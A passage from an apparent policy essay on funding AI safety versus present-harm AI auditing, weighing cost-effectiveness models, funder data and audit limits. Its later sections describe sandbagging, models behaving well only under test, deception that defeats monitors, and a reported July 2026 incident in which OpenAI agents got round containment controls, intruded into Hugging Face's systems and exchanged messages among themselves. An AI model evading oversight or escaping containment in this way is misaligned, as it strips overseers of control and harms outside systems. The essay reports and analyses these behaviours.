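Karnofsky's method also calls for more caution than the formula alone would produce. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning for it, and that adjusting the probability once and then acting on the expected value doesn't capture this.

Critics of the adjustment object that the normal prior has thin tails, so it treats very large values as practically impossible. With a mean and variance of 1, the chance that a project is worth more than 10 is less than one in a quintillion. A funder who starts from this prior has ruled out extraordinary projects before she looks at any evidence, which is why the evidence fails to change her mind.

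Real projects vary far more than that. In Tengs's data, sickle cell screening costs $236 per year of life saved and heart transplants cost $158,000, about 670 times as much. A funder whose prior allowed for such differences would still discount a rough estimate, but by much less.

For example, suppose that 99% of projects are worth 1 and the other 1% are worth 100. An analyst estimates that a project is worth 100, and this estimate is five times as likely for a project worth 100 as for one worth 1. The chance that the project is worth 100 rises from 1 in 100 to 5 in 104, so its expected value is about 5.8. If only one project in 10,000 were worth 100, the same estimate would give an expected value of about 1.05, close to Karnofsky's answer.

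Karnofsky was right that a funder should discount rough estimates, but the size of the discount should depend on how common extraordinary projects are. A health economist can count them in a list like Tengs's, but nobody has a list of finished projects to prevent human extinction. Karnofsky was arguing against the claim that a project deserves money if there is even a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and he didn't claim to have ruled out all work on existential risk.

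### Counting future people

The largest estimates of m_S come from longtermists. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use AI safety as one of several examples. They suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, and multiply that reduction by the number of people who might live in the future.

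Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of that number. In the smallest, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. The last column is the factor by which an estimate would have to shrink before a charity that saves a life for $5,000 did equally well:

| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 | Factor needed to equal the charity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 50 trillion |
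| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 50 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5,000 |

A sceptic could think Greaves and MacAskill overestimate the effect of $1 billion a thousandfold and still prefer AI safety on every row. But the 0.001 points are assumed rather than measured, and Karnofsky's adjustment reduces huge estimates like this one that rest on weak evidence.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). People who worry about extinction often think the risk is high in every century. But if it stays high, preventing one catastrophe does less good, because another will probably end humanity before long.

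Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% per century and a project cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last five centuries, counting this one, because 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The project raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, so it is worth 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 of a century. If the risk were only 1% per century, cutting it by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, but humanity could then expect to last 100 centuries if it survived this one, so the project would still be worth 0.1 of a century.

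This makes the numbers in the table much smaller. If 10 billion people live in each century and the risk stays at 20%, the $1 billion that Greaves and MacAskill describe would save the equivalent of 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. That is still better than the $5,000 charity, but a sceptic who thinks the estimated effect is more than 2.5 times too high would now prefer the charity.

Longtermists can answer that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall if humanity gets through it, a view some economists call the "time of perils". If the risk dropped to 0.1% per century after this one, survivors could expect 1,000 centuries and the cost per life would fall to $10. The case for very large weights therefore depends on a forecast of how safe people will be hundreds of years from now, as well as the forecast about AI. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good grounds for such optimism.

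*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also questions how likely a catastrophe is. One common argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so advanced AI systems will seek it and eventually take it from humanity. Thorstad replies that money also helps with almost any goal, but most people don't rob banks, because they care about other things too. To support the prediction, its defenders would have to show that AI systems will want power so much that they will accept the destruction of humanity to get it.

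Thorstad accepts that training sometimes gives a system the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one simple program for opening chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he thinks systems with a broad understanding of human values are unlikely to make catastrophic errors. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

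That exchange is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when it works on a task by itself, as the intrusions by AI agents in 2026 suggest. But Thorstad's main argument doesn't depend on the exchange. He claims that the leading arguments for a catastrophe fail. That is a good reason to lower m_S, but a funder can't tell from it whether to lower m_S by a factor of two or of 5,000.

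### What people alive today would pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) argues for large spending without giving any weight to future generations. American agencies that set safety rules value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that amount would justify spending 5% to 10% of national income annually, if doing so could remove the whole risk.

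Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

His model adds the question of how well the spending would work. These are the main assumptions in his central case:

- Without any effort, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction about ten years from now.
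- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- A single year's entire output, spent on safety, would remove half of the removable part.
- A person's remaining life is worth about 180 years of average consumption, less an allowance for the wait.

In Jones's model, people should then spend 15.8% of national income each year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Jones also ran the model many times with randomly chosen values, and the average was above 8%. In some cases it wasn't worth spending anything, mostly where the risk was low and the spending ineffective.

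The value of life in this calculation comes from studies and long official practice. Surveys of AI researchers provide some basis for the probability, since their median estimates of 5% or 10% are well above Jones's 1%. But the effectiveness of the spending is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. These figures come from changing only that assumption in Jones's equation:

| Share of the removable risk that one year's output would remove | Best annual spending |
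|---|---|
| 50% | 15.8% of national income |
| 20% | About 7% |
| 10% | Nothing |

A person who thinks money would be a fifth as effective as Jones assumes should therefore spend nothing, even if she agrees with him about the danger. The equation doesn't include the possibility that a modest sum would buy one very useful discovery, so the "nothing" in the last row shouldn't be taken too literally either.

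Jones also compares safety spending with ordinary consumption, not with other ways to save lives. In his central case, the first dollar spent on AI risk produces benefits worth about $4.20, which easily justifies giving up a dollar of consumption. But if an audit would produce benefits worth $6 for the same dollar, a funder with a fixed budget should pay for the audit. Jones's central values are a good argument for a larger total budget, but they don't show that premise 4 is false.

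The source of the money also matters, because auditing would lose no funding directly if the money came from data centres. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes the plan as diverting money from the race to build AI, and quotes Jones as saying he can't give the exact right amount.

### Several catastrophes at once

A funder considering spending 8% or 16% of national income also has to consider what it would cost to prevent other catastrophes. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whose work Jones cites, showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a government can't judge such projects one at a time. Each may pass a cost-benefit test on its own, yet carrying out all of them can leave people worse off than doing nothing.

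A country might face six unrelated catastrophes, each of which would destroy part of its income. People would permanently give up 30% of their consumption to eliminate any one of them, and preventing one costs 20%, so each project looks worthwhile on its own. But each project leaves people with less, which makes the next 20% harder to give up. After paying for all six, they would be living on about a quarter of their original consumption (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

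In Martin and Pindyck's model, the benefits of different projects add up while the costs multiply. If an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer at the rate that Jones also assumes, preventing n of the six catastrophes is as good as multiplying everyone's consumption by

(1 + 0.43n) ÷ 1.25ⁿ

The 0.43 comes from 1 ÷ 0.7 − 1, and the 1.25 from 1 ÷ 0.8.

| Catastrophes prevented | Equivalent change in consumption |
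|---|---|
| 1 | +14% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | +17% |
| 4 | +11% |
| 5 | +3% |
| 6 | −6% |

The country should prevent two and live with the risk of the other four. In this example it doesn't matter which two, but when costs and benefits differ, the government has to compare whole combinations. If projects were this large, ranking each proposal separately against the status quo, as was done at Copenhagen, could select the wrong ones.

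The effect almost disappears when projects are small. If each of the six projects cost 0.02% of consumption and people would pay 0.03% for each, all six would be worthwhile, because funding them all would not make anyone noticeably poorer. A foundation with a few million dollars can therefore ignore this problem, although it still faces ordinary opportunity cost. The problem becomes serious for anyone who uses Jones's model to ask for a tenth of national income and expects advocates of pandemic or climate spending to ask for as much.

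### Paying to find out

All these estimates assume that a funder must either pay to prevent a hazard or do nothing about it. But she can also pay for research on whether the hazard is real. The value of that research, called the value of information, is how much better her decision is likely to be once she has the result.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hazard is real. If it is, it will cause $1 billion of damage unless someone builds a $100 million safeguard, which would prevent all of it. Without more information, the expected damage is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the best choice is not to build it.

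Suppose a $2 million study would settle the matter. There is a 95% chance that it finds no hazard and nobody has to spend anything more, and a 5% chance that it finds one and the government builds the safeguard. The expected cost of the safeguard is 5% of $100 million, or $5 million. The study therefore saves $45 million on average, more than 20 times its price, even though it will probably find no hazard.

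Real studies make mistakes. Suppose this one detects a real hazard 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none:

| | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| No study, no safeguard | $50 million |
| No study, safeguard built anyway | $100 million |
| Imperfect study, safeguard built after an alarm | $23.5 million, plus $2 million for the study |

The study has a 13.5% chance of raising an alarm, so the safeguard costs $13.5 million on average. There is also a 1% chance that the hazard is real and the study misses it, which adds $10 million of expected damage. The study still saves $24.5 million on average after its own cost. It would not be worth funding if the initial probability of the hazard were below about 1.6%.

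The same calculation can also show that a study isn't worth funding. If false alarms occurred half the time, an alarm would raise the probability only from 5% to about 8%. The expected damage would be $78 million, still less than the price of the safeguard. The government wouldn't buy the safeguard whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing. Some research on speculative hazards may have the same problem, because a model that predicts disaster under nearly any assumptions can't help anyone decide whether to act.

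Whether to pay for a better estimate also depends on the prior. A funder with Karnofsky's thin-tailed prior is practically certain that no project is worth 100 times the average, so she has no reason to pay for a study that looks for one. A funder who thinks that one project in 100 might be that good can ignore a rough estimate for now and still pay to improve it. She only has to believe that the study could change what people do, even if she doubts that the hazard is real. That requires enough lead time and people who will act on the result, unlike TEPCO, which did not act on its tsunami estimate.

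## Who pays for AI auditing and for long-horizon research

Premises 1 to 3 of the opportunity-cost argument are about where money comes from and where it would otherwise go, so the best way to test them for AI is to look at what funders have done. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried something like this in 2023. She argued that groups working on AI's present harms were getting a fraction of the money that went to groups studying existential risk. Her column, which Moneycontrol carried, gives these figures:

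| Group | Works on | Money |
|---|---|---|
| European Digital Rights | Present harms | Annual budget of about $2.2 million |
| AI Now Institute | Present harms | Annual budget below $1 million |
| Future of Life Institute | Existential risk | $25 million grant programme, announced in 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety | Existential risk | $5.2 million from a single donor in 2022 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Existential risk | $11.4 million from the same donor, over five years |

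The donor in the last two rows was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By then it had spent nearly half a billion dollars on the danger of rogue AI.

The gap was real, but the figures don't all measure the same thing. The first two are annual budgets, while the Future of Life Institute's $25 million was for it to give to others. The grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI comes to about $2.3 million a year, almost exactly the budget of European Digital Rights. The half-billion also built up over several years. Olson left out whatever universities, regulators and companies were spending on bias and privacy.

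She also didn't show where the money would have gone otherwise. She suggested that the gap came from ideology and from commerce, since some safety groups build powerful models that make their early donors a profit. If she was right about commerce, part of the money was investment, and those donors would probably have bought shares in something else before they funded a digital rights campaign. Her column supports premise 4 better, because a group that examines AI in healthcare, criminal justice and education on less than $1 million a year probably has a lot of useful work it can't afford to do.

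### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that does theoretical and experimental alignment research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of this depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs.

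Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, also depends on Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put its grant at $36 million, while Coefficient Giving mentions more than $70 million over two years. The larger sum may include the smaller one, so adding them could count the same money twice.

The British government's AI Security Institute runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the other partners, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and two British public research funders.

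Work on present harms also has new funding. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla, launched a coalition called Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year programme on democracy, education, culture, work and security. AI companies have begun to contribute as well. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund made its first commitment, $200 million, to study how AI affects workers.

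The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to classify. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an informal digest of grantmakers, estimates that the foundation will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026.

| Funder and recipient | Amount | Purpose | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $160 million | Alignment research | $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs |
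| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research | $36 million, or over $70 million | AI control and related research | Two years, for the larger figure |
| Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, to new organisations | $200,000 to over $200 million each | Starting AI safety organisations | Catastrophic risks from AI only |
| Alignment Project, to 60 first projects | Over £27 million in the fund | Alignment research | Research proposals that pass expert review |
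| OpenAI Foundation | About $250 million in 2026 (estimate) | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI's effect on young people | Set by the foundation |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | AI's effects on society | One or more of five subject areas |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $200 million | AI's effects on workers | First commitment only |

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates for all the funders it covers add up to roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting because funders also give to each other. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, so Olson could repeat her complaint with larger numbers. The comparison would have the same problem as before, because one coalition's pledge isn't all that society spends on AI's present harms.

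It is also unclear how much of the $500 million is new. The ten foundations will make some of the grants from their existing programmes and the rest through a pooled fund. If the Ford Foundation would have supported a labour group anyway and now counts the grant under Humanity AI, it has only relabelled the grant, as some aid ministries did with irrigation schemes. The pooled fund is easier to check. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, among others. A grant of that size is small by the standards of AI safety, but it is more than half of what AI Now had for all of 2023.

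### Which of this money could move

Project Tailwind is Coefficient Giving's call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for applicants says that Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI. If a team proposed to audit hiring software for age bias, no person would read the proposal. Cancelling Project Tailwind would still leave that team without money, so premise 3 is false in its case.

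But the restriction applies only to the hazard, not to the kind of work. The same page lists auditing experience as something Coefficient Giving would like founders to have. The funder already pays for some testing. The Longterm Wiki (2026) records its gift of $10 million over three years to the research organisation RAND, partly to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Coefficient Giving could therefore respond to critics who think long-horizon research takes money from testing today's most capable models by moving $10 million from alignment theory to audits of that kind next year. Critics who want bias audits would first have to persuade it to change the purpose of its AI programme.

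Some donors fund an even narrower range of work. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* limits one donor's funding to work that might help delay or avert a superintelligence with the wrong goals, so none of that budget would go to present harms.

The OpenAI Foundation is different because a single team there handles both model safety and AI's effect on young people. If its budget for the year is fixed, d is 1. The two public research funders behind the Alignment Project could have spent their share on studies of discrimination or privacy instead. So the opportunity-cost argument is most convincing against funders with broad purposes, who supply a minority of the money.

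### Who pays for audits

The main possible funders of an audit are the developer, a charity and the taxpayer. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers to pay for annual audits from 2028.

If the law requires developers to pay for these audits, most of the opportunity-cost argument no longer applies. A foundation that funds alignment theory does not reduce an audit budget that comes out of a company's revenue. The law may even free some charitable money, because a foundation that used to pay for the same tests could fund something else.

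Auditors paid by the developers they assess have a conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year, a third of its income, from one developer and finds a serious flaw a week before the developer launches a new model. A harsh report might delay the launch, and the developer could hire a more lenient firm the following year. The auditor can try to keep the client without lying by choosing an easier test, accepting a promise to fix the flaw later, or describing the flaw so vaguely that nobody worries. An auditor that reports honestly may lose business to less honest competitors.

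Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* page cites finance's independent auditors as an example of what AI has lacked. Companies choose and pay those auditors too, so finance has had the same conflict of interest.

One remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the auditor. The Alignment Project already funds research this way. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to it in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, but the AI Security Institute runs the selection. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that its money doesn't influence the process. A regulator could similarly collect a levy from developers and assign each of them an auditor. This would remove auditors' fear of losing a client, but not every source of pressure. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA and can't choose their reviewers,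 yet the Institute of Medicine complained that the deadlines tied to those fees had weakened the agency's safety work.

Public money doesn't guarantee independence either: the Atomic Energy Commission censored its own laboratory's reports on emergency cooling.

Charities can pay for audits without having a model to sell, but their donors may own part of an AI company. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, relies on money from Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* put their stake at about $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Any gains therefore go to their causes rather than to the couple, but a damaging report on Anthropic could still reduce what they have to give away.

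### Two budgets that rose together

Coefficient Giving is also a good place to test whether spending on speculative hazards displaces spending on present ones, because it funds both AI safety and global health. Malaria is an extremely well-documented hazard, though it isn't a harm from AI.

The foundation first set aside $175 million in 2026 for charities that GiveWell recommends, then raised this to $1 billion in July. Reid (2026) announced the next increase on 30 November in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. It added $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028, bringing the three-year total to $4.5 billion. So health giving rose steeply over the same period that AI safety giving roughly tripled.

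A defender of AI safety might conclude that the displacement rate is zero. But as with climate aid, the totals can't show what health would have received if the AI budget hadn't grown. That budget rose by about $650 million between 2025 and 2026, and health received $1 billion in 2026. Here are four possible answers:

| Health giving in 2026 if the AI budget had stayed at its 2025 level | Displacement rate d |
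|---|---|
| $800 million | −0.31 |
| $1 billion | 0 |
| $1.2 billion | 0.31 |
| $1.65 billion | 1 |

All four are consistent with the accounts. Both budgets can rise because the donors are willing to spend more. Reid says the health budget grew mainly because Moskovitz and Tuna want to give their money away faster. They also expect many new donors soon and want to help good charities expand before the new money arrives. Coefficient Giving gives this second reason for its AI grants too.

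Over a longer period, displacement looks more likely. Moskovitz and Tuna had roughly $21 billion left in late 2025, about half of it in their foundation, and want to give away the vast majority of their fortune. Each dollar they give to alignment research will therefore eventually leave one less for other causes, unless the grant somehow adds to the fortune. Forbes India reports that global health has received the largest share of their giving so far. It would be surprising if none of the AI safety money came at its expense, even if the loss falls in, say, 2035 and never appears in a budget.

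The Malaria Consortium received a health grant of $62.6 million to hand out more than 16 million insecticide-treated nets in Nigeria, enough to protect over 27 million people. At the same cost per net, Resolution's $160 million would pay for about 41 million nets, for some 69 million people. This estimate is based on an average, and the next 41 million nets might do less good than the last 16 million. Reid accepts that more funding lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants, but he expects many excellent opportunities to remain.

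This opportunity cost is awkward for the critics in the AI dispute because, although it is large and fairly easy to describe, it falls on children at risk of malaria. Nothing in Coefficient Giving's record suggests that the money would otherwise have gone to groups like AI Now. Such groups had other supporters, and foundations kept funding them after the extinction warnings of 2023.

### Whether people are scarcer than money

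Several funders now say that money no longer holds AI safety back. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work, and tells applicants to Project Tailwind that talent is the most important constraint on theirs. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours argues in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that there aren't enough people to assess grants. Peter Favaloro, who made grants in technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, earlier admitted that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving, and added that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

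The estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* show how thinly some evaluators are spread:

| Funder | Expected AI safety giving in 2026 | Staff | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 8 | $4 million |

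Coefficient Giving has responded by deciding faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The foundation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Faster decisions save staff time but leave less time to find out whether a project is good.

There is evidence on the other side too. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at least 740 went unfunded. Some of those were presumably weak. But Zvi (2025), who assessed applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he found more good ones than the fund could support. He also lacked the time to investigate all the promising ones seriously.

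Funding shortages also vary by project size and country. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, by the founders of a new funding database, explains that many small projects fall below large funders' thresholds. A foundation looking to place $20 million doesn't help a researcher who needs $30,000 to get through another quarter. In China, ChinaTalk reports, many talented people want to work on AI safety but can't find paid positions. Surplus money in San Francisco does little to help them because Chinese law makes it difficult for foreign donors to fund such positions.

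A shortage of people would matter a great deal for premise 2, because the amount of work can shrink while its budget grows. Suppose an auditing group has $3 million and employs 15 people at $200,000 each. Well-funded alignment institutes then compete for the same people, and the going rate rises to $300,000. The auditors' donors raise the budget by 20%, to $3.6 million, but this pays for only 12 people. Someone who looked only at budgets would think auditing had gained, even though the group had lost a fifth of its staff.

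Such a brain drain may be happening. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries. The field was tiny when Krakovna dismissed the brain drain in 2018, but it no longer is, and Project Tailwind is looking for auditors. But her other point, that the two problems attract different kinds of people, still holds for much of the work. A mathematician who moves from number theory to alignment wasn't on a team that examines hiring software, and couldn't easily join one.

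The same fact makes the loss harder to reverse. If a foundation closed an alignment institute, it could move the money to auditing in a day, but the researchers would need months or years to learn employment law and the statistics of discrimination. Many might prefer to join an AI company. So if people are the scarce resource, a critic would do more for auditing by paying to train auditors than by criticizing grants for alignment.

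Organisations can be scarce as well. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht counts only a handful of AI policy advocacy groups in Washington that could use a large amount of new money. He expects donors either to give those groups more than they can use well or to hold back. His subject is political spending rather than research, but the same could happen to auditors. If 30 developers needed audits in 2028 and there were only four competent firms, a larger budget would at first mostly raise the firms' prices.

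### If AI shares fall

Much of the expected new money depends on the value of AI companies. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (KSL) reports that Anthropic went public in autumn 2026, valued at $1.5 trillion, and that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told the news site Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but Stan notes that this estimate assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

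By a rough calculation from figures in UA.News, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is worth about $80 billion at a share price of about $95. Employees may have pledged another $23 billion, and the company would add about $53 billion to match their gifts. If the share price fell by 80%, the total would drop from $156 billion to about $31 billion.

Nobody knows how likely that is. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked about the chance of such a fall at the leading AI companies within two years. One respondent had got an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's own model, and would have guessed higher. This is too weak a forecast to plan around, but a funder can't treat the risk as negligible.

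Even $31 billion is about 17 times the $1.8 billion that AI safety may receive in 2026. The more likely immediate problem is that donors who had planned to sell shares at $95 would decide to wait. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are also heavily exposed to AI, so the older donors might have to cut back at the same time as the new ones.

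A fall in funding would also revive competition between causes, which is less visible while the pool of money is growing. Suppose a foundation plans to spend $3 billion next year, half on health and half on AI safety, and has already promised the health money to its grantees. If its income drops by $1 billion, the whole cut falls on AI safety, which is left with $500 million. If it had promised the AI money instead, health would lose the $1 billion. Coefficient Giving has made large promises to both causes, including $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and two- or three-year grants to AI organisations, so in a bad year the causes to which it has promised nothing would lose money first.

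One of Chen's correspondents suggested that this might not matter much, because safety money would do less good if AI had stalled. That depends on why the price fell. If the technology had stopped improving, m_S would fall along with the budget. But investors might also sell because interest rates rose or a rival had a better model, and then the danger would be as great as before, with less money to reduce it.

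Bias in software already on sale would remain even if the developer's share price collapsed. Funding for audits required by law would be fairly secure, because a developer has to pay for them for as long as it stays in business, but voluntary audits would be among the easier expenses for a struggling company to cut.

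## What auditing and long-horizon research need from each other

Auditing and long-horizon research are complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers the value of the other. This affects whether auditing loses or gains overall from each dollar given to long-horizon research. If the research makes each audit more useful, auditing can gain overall even when the money comes out of the audit budget.

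Suppose a foundation spends $6 million a year on six audits, each with a 30% chance of catching a serious flaw, so it catches 1.8 flaws a year on average. It then moves $2 million of that into research on better tests and pays for only four audits a year. Measured in dollars, d is 1. But if the new tests raise the chance to 60%, four audits catch 2.4 flaws a year on average, so d measured in flaws caught is negative. Until the research succeeds, the four audits catch an average of only 1.2 flaws a year, and if it never succeeds, nothing makes up for the loss.

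The example assumes that auditors are short of methods as well as money, and at nearly every stage of an audit they are.

### What auditors can't yet do

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of audit for companies that build the most advanced models. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates:

| Level | Length | Cost | What the auditor could still miss |
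|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that interferes with the auditor's own monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways of evading checks |

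When they wrote in January 2026, only a few audits had reached even the first level. They thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if funders invested heavily soon. Until someone does the research needed to make them possible, funders can't buy an audit at either level. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and could benefit from such spending, but they also admit the limits of what those organisations can offer.

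An auditor first needs access to the model. Most outside evaluators can only send it questions and read the answers, as an ordinary user does. Deeper access includes versions with the safeguards switched off, training records and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies fear theft, so auditors need a way to examine weights without being able to copy them. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tried one such method, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

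Auditors also can't easily tell whether a company has shown them everything. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 intrusion was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. An audit limited to OpenAI's products would have missed it. Researchers are working on ways to account for a company's computing power, so that a large undisclosed training run would leave a gap in the records.

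The auditor then compares what she finds with stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive safety standards in existing law, which mostly requires companies to have some safety policy. So she can check whether a company followed its own rules, but often not whether those rules are good enough. A bridge inspector can calculate how much load a cracked beam will bear, but nobody can calculate how much harm to expect from an AI agent that breaks a rule in one test out of a thousand, because nobody knows how closely behaviour in tests predicts harm outside them.

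Much of the unfinished research is about the tests themselves. A model that fails at a dangerous task might succeed with a more skilful tester. It might also be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behaving well only when it detects a test. At the second level, auditors are supposed to look for sandbagging partly by examining the model's internal workings. That depends on interpretability, which Krakovna named in 2018 as a problem where progress would help both sides.

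Rare failures are hard to detect even if the model isn't hiding anything. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tasks and sees no violations. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, she would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none, so her result leaves open a rate of 3,000 failures per million tasks. To rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, she would need about three million clean tasks. Estimating very low probabilities is one of the theoretical subjects that interest Resolution, the alignment institute that Coefficient Giving funds. If researchers could estimate such rates from a model's internal structure, auditors could run far fewer tests.

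Next, the auditor must judge what the results mean for the whole company. A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts passes its own test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages around the time of the July intrusion, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Testing one agent alone could not have shown what they would do together. Brundage and colleagues want a standard way to combine evidence about models, computers and management into one argument about a company's safety, but this too needs more research.

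A published audit's conclusion can go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Researchers are trying to detect such changes from outside. They are also developing cryptographic proofs that would let a company show that a statement about its system is true without revealing anything else, but these still take too much computing for large systems. Companies can also influence what an audit covers, when it happens and whether anyone publishes it, and more technical research won't change that.

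Some of the missing work is engineering rather than long-horizon research. Giving auditors secure access and building tools to track changes might take a year or two, and someone who opposes speculative research could still fund both. Auditing and long-horizon research most clearly complement each other in interpretability, the estimation of rare failures, and research on whether good behaviour in tests carries over to other settings. Resolution makes the last of these central to its programme. But some of its theory concerns guarantees that depend on assumptions real training may not meet, so auditors may never be able to use that part.

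### A hazard changes category

Auditors and investigators can help researchers in turn by showing which failures occur in practice. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this behaviour as at odds with the goals of their assigned tasks.

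Before 2026, people worried about such behaviour mainly because of arguments about how AI training might go wrong. Redwood Research's podcast episode *The OpenAI HuggingFace incident* refers to two imagined accounts of AI failure, from 2019 and 2021. Unauthorised entry into outside systems by AI agents is now a documented hazard, while a loss of control that endangers humanity is still speculative.

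AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disputes that "speculative risk" can be separated out and given low priority. The intrusion is good evidence for this reply. In 2025, a funder who supported only work on documented hazards would have turned down research on a hazard that had a recorded victim a year later. But the intrusion is a single case chosen with hindsight, like the tsunami estimate at Fukushima.

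The incident gave researchers specific explanations to test. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the incident. Breakthrough Journal attributes the behaviour partly to training that rewarded models for undetected cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have inadvertently contributed. If this explanation is right, models should break fewer rules when developers catch more of the cheating during training.

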